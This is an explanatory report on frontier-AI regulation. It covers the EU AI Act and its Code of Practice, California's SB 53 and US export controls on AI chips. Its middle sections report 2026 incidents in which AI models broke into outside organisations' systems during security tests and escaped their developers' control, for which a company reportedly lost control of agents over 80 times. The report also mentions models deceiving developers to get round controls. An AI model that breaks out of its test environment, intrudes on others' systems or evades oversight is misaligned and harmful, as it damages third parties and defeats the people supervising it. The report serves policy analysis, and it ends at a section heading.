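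The Seoul summit influenced the details of these rules more than the decision to adopt them. EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies announced their Seoul commitments, so the commitments did not influence the Act's text. But the Act left much of the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code over the following year, and developers that follow it must have a safety framework much like those the companies had promised in Seoul. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that leading developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was uneven.

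### The AI Act's duties

The AI Act's strictest rules for model developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is the risk that the abilities of the most advanced models could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also classify other models as carrying systemic risk based on their abilities. An American or Chinese developer has the same duties as a European one if it offers its model in the EU.

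Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including tests in which people try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

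The Act sets no limit on acceptable risk, and Article 55 has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop work on a model that is too dangerous.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models that were on the EU market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### How the Code of Practice helps a company

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these broad duties into procedures. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

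Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can point to the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that does not has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But signing does not guarantee compliance, and only formal European technical standards can create a legal presumption of it.

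A signatory with a new model should go through roughly these steps:

1. Write a safety framework and give the AI Office a copy.
2. Examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. It should also look for others.
3. Test the model, normally with help from independent outside evaluators.
4. Compare the results with limits it set in advance, and hold the model back if the risk is unacceptable.
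5. Send the AI Office a report on the model, usually by the day of release.

The Code also gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death.

As under the Seoul commitments, the company chooses its own limits. The main difference is that officials can now read its reasoning and ask for more. The public sees much less, because a signatory has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

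### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included just over two dozen companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe. Mistral AI had not published the framework it promised in Seoul, so the Code may have led it to write one, though the company could have sent that framework only to the AI Office. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

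Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis, since the Act lets developers do their testing internally and the Code generally calls for outside evaluators as well. Article 55 still applies to Meta, which must find another way to show compliance. The Commission has warned that companies that don't sign may get more requests for information.

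xAI signed only the safety chapter. It considered the Code's copyright rules an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. The safety chapter does not seem to have made xAI stricter at first, because a few weeks later the company published the final framework from which it had dropped its specific capability thresholds.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

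The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties, refusing access, or giving incomplete or misleading answers. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

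It is less clear whether the Commission has enough staff to use these powers well. Its evaluation unit had 36 people a few days before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders about the problem. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

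Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention also start from declarations, but they then visit the plant. The Commission has the legal power to examine a model in a similar way, but it does not appear to have used that power by early December.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Most of its duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

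Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it deals with catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

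The framework must cover the developer's thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and security for unreleased model weights. It must also explain how the developer handles risks from models it uses internally. The developer regularly sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of those risks.

The most important part of SB 53 is the duty to follow the framework. A company that ignored its own policy under the Seoul commitments could expect only criticism, but California law now prohibits companies from ignoring their frameworks or making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with them.

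But SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a company can reduce its risk of violating the framework by promising very little. It can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Seoul commitments had the same weakness, which the California legislature largely left in place.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary that does not identify companies.

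SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents when they warn the authorities or their managers about a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel for such warnings and keep the employee informed of their response. An engineer who does not do this safety work but notices a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

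Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and they are capped at $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with $20 billion in worldwide revenue would be $600 million. Several SB 53 violations would cost such a company less than one large training run, so the law probably has more effect through publicity than through fines.

### One duty in three texts

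The duty to assess severe risk before release appears in the Seoul commitments, the EU's Code and SB 53.

| | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Signatories' frontier models | Signatories' models with systemic risk | Frontier models from developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Risks to assess | Severe risks, which each company defines | Four named risks, plus others the company identifies | Catastrophic risks, which the statute defines |
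| Timing | Before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Throughout the model's life, with a full assessment before release | Before release, in the way the company's framework describes |
| Who sets the acceptable level of risk | The company | The company | The company |
| Who sees the results | The public, except for sensitive details | The AI Office | The public, in a summary |
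| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 leaves the testing method to the developer, which must describe how it assesses a model, follow that description and publish a summary of the results when it releases the model. The EU's Code is much more specific about what a good assessment involves. A company that wanted to do the minimum would therefore find SB 53 easier to satisfy, although SB 53 would make its poor work more visible to the public.

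### The incidents of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI disclosed first, on 21 July, saying that its unreleased models had caused an incident that the AI company Hugging Face had reported a week earlier (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026)). Anthropic said its model had gained access to three organisations.

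SB 53 did not require the companies to report the Hugging Face incident. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the incident fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

The statute defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model can therefore break into another company's systems without meeting the definition.

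On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. This was a notable change of position, since OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it became law. But the company had just been embarrassed by the conduct it wanted to regulate, and a stricter law would also bind its competitors.

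The AI Act's reporting duty was also hard to apply. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but lawyers and consultants disagree about whether it had to. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required the report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the incident reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

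The disagreement is possible because the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a software company might involve none of these, unless it exposed personal data or a regulator treated the damage to computer systems as harm to property. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI had signed, applies more clearly because it expressly sets deadlines for reporting cyberattacks.

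OpenAI did not file a formal report on a later discovery, known as the RubyGems incident. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this in September and said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on the same unsettled definition. The system also relies heavily on the developer's judgement, since the company decides first whether an incident is serious.

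### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the requests did not go to every developer, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. She did not name the recipients.

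OpenAI and Anthropic had both received formal requests by mid-October (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026, drawing on Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Virkkunen said on 9 October that the first requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

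In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

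If the Commission goes ahead, the companies are likely to argue that the Act doesn't cover what happened. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Some lawyers say the summer's incidents fall within this exemption because they happened during tests, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

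The exemption makes it hard to fine a company for the break-ins themselves, at least if they involved only unreleased models. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, and these tests were supposed to stay inside the laboratory.

The Commission would have a stronger case in two situations. If a company was testing a model it had already released, the exemption, by its wording, would not apply. If a company released the tested model later, Article 55 would require it to have assessed the risks from developing the model as well as from its use. The Commission could then ask whether the assessment took proper account of what had happened in testing. Its case would be weakest against a developer that never released the model.

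The Seoul promise to assess risks covers more than the law does because it has no exemption for research. The EU has made the promise enforceable mainly for models that reach the market, but the incidents of 2026 happened before that stage.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court, two months after his office said it was investigating the Hugging Face incident. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws but not SB 53.

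California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, including misleading the public. The state's civil code also lets officials go to court to end a public nuisance, which is a danger to the community. California cities and counties have used public nuisance claims against companies that sold lead paint.

The choice of laws is understandable. If the summer's incidents were not critical safety incidents, the state could not penalise OpenAI under SB 53 for failing to report them. SB 53 also provides for penalties, whereas Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models. A nuisance claim suits that goal because its purpose is to remove the danger.

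One of the state's three main allegations is that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and ignored or missed warning signs for weeks. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's introduction does not explain how serious each episode was, so the number alone is weak evidence of how dangerous they were.

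The state also alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public. The company had said that it tested models in secure conditions with constant oversight, but it allegedly failed to follow its own internal policies. If the court accepts this claim, a developer's public statements about safety could create liability under ordinary consumer law, even where no AI statute requires the developer to make or honor them. Companies might respond by testing more carefully, or by publishing less about their testing.

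Third, the state alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. The state says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026)).

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company took the problem seriously and had cooperated constructively with the attorney general (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Other developers had similar incidents, so the complaint of selective treatment is reasonable, but it is not a defense against the claims that OpenAI misled the public or withheld information from investigators.

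The case is at an early stage, and the allegations are unproven. Even if the state wins, the judgment would concern two general laws, so it would not settle what SB 53 requires.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity risk. The company replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods. California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case. The dispute shows why precise wording matters more once a framework is legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to make the next version less precise.

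### What developers did differently

Some of the clearest changes are in the documents developers publish. In December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework written to meet the new law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The compliance framework is easy to trace to SB 53, but the separation has a drawback for outsiders. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it changed the voluntary policy, not the document it had designated for compliance with the statute.

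The Code of Practice probably influenced Google DeepMind's framework. In September 2025, two months after the Commission published the Code, the company added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks, using the same wording as one of the Code's four named risks. Google DeepMind had done its own research on manipulation, so it may have been planning the change anyway. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. It signed the Code three months later, so it should now assess manipulation for the AI Office, but its public framework doesn't show whether it does.

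OpenAI's report to the EU on the Hugging Face incident is better evidence of changed conduct. Before the AI Act, no developer had to send a regulator a formal report of this kind, and the Commission can confirm that it received this one, so the report meets the test for a verifiable conduct change. However, the change is in reporting and came only after Hugging Face had made the incident public. The missing report on RubyGems suggests that the new practice is not yet consistent.

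The Commission's requests have probably also made companies disclose more to officials. OpenAI and Anthropic at first chose what to give the AI Office, and both later answered its formal questions. Outsiders cannot see the answers, and they may be incomplete, since OpenAI allegedly gave California very little even under subpoena.

Compliance with the AI Act's simpler duties has been poor. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, a duty that began in August 2025 for new models. A year later, many had published only cursory information or none, and the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright, as Euractiv reported. If companies were slow to complete a standard form that anyone can check, their confidential risk assessments may well have gaps too.

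Neither law appears to have made a developer delay or withdraw a model. The nearest case is OpenAI's decision to slow work on its Astra model in August 2026. SB 53 was in force by then, so OpenAI was legally bound to follow its published framework. Ignoring the framework's rule on Critical capabilities would therefore have been riskier than a year earlier. But the rule was older than the law, and the Hugging Face incident was another reason to slow down.

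OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to the Commission's November questions could help separate these causes, because the Commission asked what each company has changed since the incidents. It has not published the replies.

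## Export controls on AI chips

American law bars companies from sending the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence from the US government. A seller that breaks this rule risks fines, prosecution and a ban on exporting anything else. Few of the AI developers' pledges or reporting duties carry such penalties, so the chip controls are one of the strongest examples of an enforceable rule. They are also the weakest example of an international norm, because other governments did not agree to most of them.

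### The Wassenaar lists and the American rules

Export licensing is based partly on the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996 and has 42 member states, including the United States, Japan, Russia and most of Europe, but not China. The Arrangement is not a treaty. Its members change their shared control lists by consensus, which has been much harder to reach on new technologies since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

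The list of dual-use goods (civilian products that also have military uses) covers some electronics and powerful computers, but the current limits on AI chips are US rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, introduced them in October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

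A few allies have also adopted export controls, mainly on chipmaking machines. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of some of these machines in 2023. A later American rule on quantum computers, chipmaking tools and other technologies created a licence exception called "implemented export controls", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*. The exception lets exporters ship to countries that have adopted equivalent controls without an American licence. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that US senators have proposed compelling the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

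The AI chip controls are better described as United States policy than as an interstate norm. States share the method of requiring licenses for listed items, but the United States alone chose the chips, the thresholds and most of the restricted buyers. The controls apply abroad because the United States claims authority over chips made anywhere with American technology, including Nvidia chips manufactured in Taiwan. Malaysia never agreed to the controls, but a Malaysian company has to follow them because it has few other places to buy such chips.

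### What a company must do before it ships

The seller begins by classifying the product. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the American control list, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The main test is a chip's total processing performance (TPP), the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The strictest category starts at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for chips with high performance relative to their area. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

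Next, the seller checks where the chip is going and who will receive it. Since November 2023, a company has also needed a licence to supply a firm if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that this applies even when the firm itself is located elsewhere, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* gives Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates as examples.

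The seller must also check the Entity List, which names companies that cannot receive specified goods without a licence. In September 2025 BIS extended these restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies, but the government suspended the new rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). A further notice, listed in PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*, prolongs the suspension. A listed company's subsidiary may therefore still be able to buy goods without the licence its parent would need.

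The seller then asks what the buyer will do with the chips. American export law treats a company as having "knowledge" of a forbidden use if it was aware that the use was highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by avoiding obvious questions.

If a sale needs a licence, officials can refuse the licence or attach conditions to it. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved chips comparable to Nvidia's H200 from presumed refusal to case-by-case review for China. Under the rule's conditions, a seller's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half of its shipments of that chip to American customers for domestic use. The recipient must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and every shipment must undergo testing in the United States before export.

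Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) points out that the US government has used licence conditions to impose many of the checks in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration declined to enforce. For example, when the government approved sales to the Middle East, it announced "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Two companies selling the same chip may therefore have different duties, and outsiders may never see the licences that contain them.

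Companies must keep export records for five years, and American agents can visit buyers abroad to check that goods are where they should be. The maximum civil penalty is several hundred thousand dollars per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Deliberate violations can lead to 20 years in prison. BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which would be the most serious threat for a chip seller with customers around the world.

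### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could often rent access to them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, data centres could therefore serve customers in places where shipping the hardware required a licence.

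On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule to close this gap. It took effect three days later, with public comments due by 19 January 2027. The rule was unusual in that, according to the BIS (2026) press release, it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Days earlier, the Treasury Secretary had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

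The new licence requirement covers chips for any data centre in the world that will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the requirement is meant to make it harder for these companies to train advanced models. Officials will decide each application on its merits.

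"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, or about 760 H100 chips. This is small by the standards of frontier developers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, which have about the same TPP as the H100. That cluster would have been nearly three times the threshold.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count as one if they share resources and balance work between them. An operator therefore cannot necessarily stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work across several buildings.

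The duty also continues after the sale. If a data centre bought chips for one purpose and later starts supplying significant computing power to a Chinese-owned customer, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by about 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media companies are exempt.

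The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. BIS also warned that it might punish countries that tolerate evasion, possibly with import restrictions.

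Finally, the rule tightened the checks that chip factories must make on designers from certain countries, and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. The repeal removed an unused control on exporting AI model weights, although the US government had placed export controls on Anthropic's models in June.

### A data centre in Malaysia

Suppose Meranti, an invented company with Malaysian owners, runs a data centre in Johor and orders 2,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which have the same TPP as the H100. It plans to rent half to local banks and half to Kapok, a model developer registered in Singapore whose parent company is in Shenzhen.

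1. The seller classifies the chips and finds that their performance is far above the limit.
2. It checks the destination. Because Malaysia is one of the five named countries and Meranti has no American parent, the whole order needs a licence, including the chips for the banks.
3. It asks who will use the chips. Kapok's Singapore registration does not help, because its ultimate parent is Chinese.
4. It adds up Kapok's share. A thousand chips with a TPP of 15,800 each come to 15.8 million, which exceeds 12 million, so the remote access rule applies as well.
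5. The seller applies for a licence and tells BIS about both uses. BIS might approve the order, refuse it or approve it only without Kapok.

If Kapok rented 700 chips, the total would be about 11.1 million, and the remote access rule would not apply unless linked data centres put Kapok over the threshold. Meranti would be wise to count its other Chinese-owned customers too. If Kapok used the chips only to recommend products in an online shop, the remote access rule would not apply either, but Meranti would still need a licence because it is in Malaysia. If Meranti had an American owner, it would no longer need a licence for being in Malaysia, but the remote access requirement would still apply.

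Meranti might instead have bought all 2,000 chips for the banks in 2025. If the banks later left and Kapok took their place, Meranti would have to get the licence itself. Many data centre operators have never applied for one, because they thought export control was their supplier's job.

Nscale, a British firm, rents Nvidia chips in Norway and Iceland to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Nscale must now apply for a licence to continue. A refusal would be very expensive, because ByteDance once provided 73% of Nscale's revenue and Nscale is planning to list its shares in the United States.

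Malaysia's government has accepted the rule only in part. The trade minister asked Washington how the rule treats data centre services for third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). He said his ministry would notify 117 approved data centre projects once it had official word of the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). On 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026).

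His objection won't help Meranti much, since its supplier still needs an American licence. Malaysia also has a lot to lose from a dispute. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted RM123.5 billion in data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and some of those projects depend on demand from Chinese companies.

### Who has which duties

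| Company | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Chip and server sellers | Classify the product, find out who owns the buyer and who will use the data centre, get a licence, report exempt sales and keep records |
| Data centre and cloud firms | Identify customers and their ultimate parents, measure the computing power each receives, and get a licence before supplying a significant amount to a restricted company |
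| AI developers that rent computing power | Tell the supplier who owns them; a Chinese-owned developer can rent above the threshold only if the supplier has a licence |
| AI developers that buy chips for their own data centres abroad | The same duties as other data centre owners |

The burden of export controls on AI chips falls mostly on sellers and cloud firms. An American developer that rents chips at home may hardly notice the controls, while a Chinese developer mainly experiences them as a shortage of chips. The controls determine which developers can get computing power, but they do not require either developer to test a model, report an incident or stop a dangerous project.

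### What happened to companies that broke the rules

The largest recent penalty was for exporting chipmaking machines, not AI chips. In February 2026 the American manufacturer Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping the machines without licences to a Chinese company on the Entity List. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, which is the legal maximum, and was the second-highest BIS had ever imposed.

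Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026) identifies the customer as the chipmaker SMIC and counts 56 shipments or attempted shipments between November 2020 and July 2022. The company must audit its China-related exports twice and send BIS the results. BIS also imposed a three-year export ban but suspended it, so the ban will take effect only if the company fails to pay or meet the other terms. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without taking action.

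According to the BIS (2026) announcement of the settlement, the compliance employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work at the company, though BIS did not say whether the company dismissed them. No developer has faced such audits or departures for breaking a voluntary pledge. Still, the penalty came more than three years after the last shipment and was less than 1% of the company's annual revenue of about $28 billion.

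In a smaller case in 2026, Exyte, a German firm that designs and builds chip factories, agreed to pay about $1.5 million over goods its Chinese business supplied to a company on the Entity List. Like the Applied Materials case, this one shows that BIS will pursue a foreign company, or a foreign subsidiary, for deliveries made entirely outside the United States.

In March 2026, prosecutors announced an indictment in New York of three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including one of its founders, over an alleged scheme to divert AI servers to China. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 as part of the scheme, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. The larger figure is the value of the purchases, not the amount proven to have reached China. Prosecutors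 did not charge Super Micro itself. Two of the defendants had been arrested when the case became public, and the third was a fugitive. The case does not appear to have reached a verdict.

The Megaspeed investigation involves even larger sums. The company's deals with Nvidia reportedly total $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), though only some of those chips may have gone to China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month, and American agents and Singapore police inspected the company's premises. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

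Nvidia's decision suggests that enforcement can work without a penalty, since Nvidia lost a very large customer within weeks of a request for records. But Megaspeed had already bought many of its chips by then, and BIS has little power over chips that are already abroad. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS said that data centres that had received advanced chips without a required licence did not have to stop using them for the time being (Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*).

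### How many chips reach China anyway

There is no official count of diverted chips. The most widely cited estimate for a single year comes from Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In 2025 they estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

In 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the chips diverted by the end of 2025 had computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips, with a middle estimate of about 660,000. This estimate cannot be compared with the count of chips diverted in a single year to tell whether diversion is growing, because it covers several years and measures computing power, and a newer chip can count as more than two H100s.

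The width of both ranges matters more than the middle figures. At the low end of the 2024 estimate, diversion is a minor problem, while at the high end it would supply several of the largest data centres of that time. Court cases can't narrow the range much because they reveal only the diversion that investigators noticed. If prosecutors can prove the $510 million alleged in the Super Micro indictment, the very lowest estimates for 2025 would look doubtful.

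These estimates also leave out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, so they do not cover all the American computing power that Chinese developers use. Renting chips abroad was generally legal before November 2026.

### Compliance and effect

Chip sellers have changed their conduct. After the 2022 rules, Nvidia stopped selling its best chips in China and designed weaker ones that stayed within the limits. When the US government extended the licence requirement to one of these, the H20, in April 2025, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use as planned. This meets the test for a verifiable conduct change because the cost was high, Nvidia's accounts are public and the dates closely match the rule. However, Nvidia changed its conduct as a chip seller, and it was responding to American law rather than to anything states had agreed through Wassenaar.

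It is much harder to establish whether the controls slow Chinese developers. The best evidence that they do comes from the developers themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Demand for rented and diverted chips supports this. ByteDance would have had little reason to become the main customer of a data centre company operating in Norway and Iceland if it could easily have bought equally good chips at home.

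Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025. He argued that American companies had lost half of the Chinese market because of them and that they had pushed China to develop its own chips faster. Huang had an interest in opposing the controls, since they reduce Nvidia's sales. His second point is still a serious one, because a Chinese chip industry that developed under the restrictions could eventually supply AI developers whom Washington could then no longer cut off.

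DeepSeek built a strong model with relatively few chips, and people who think the controls have failed often cite it as evidence. It used H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with the first American limits and could legally sell there until October 2023. DeepSeek's success shows that the 2022 limits were too loose to stop a capable developer, and perhaps that scarcity encourages efficient methods. It does not show what the company would have achieved without those chips, or with ten times as many.

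The two sides are partly answering different questions. A control can fail to keep Chinese developers from producing good models and still leave them with fewer chips for experiments and for serving customers. To measure how much the controls delay Chinese developers, a researcher would need to know how fast they would have advanced with unrestricted access, which nobody can observe. American policy has also changed too often for any one set of controls to show its effect. The government tightened the rules in 2023, allowed some H200 sales in January 2026 and restricted chip rentals in November.

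The controls have probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, but there isn't enough evidence to estimate the delay in months. The remote access rule may provide better evidence after its February deadline. If companies such as Nscale lose or fail to get licences to serve Chinese customers, researchers can check whether developers postpone models or switch to Chinese chips. If BIS approves most applications, the main result of the rule will be a record of who is renting which chips.

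## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

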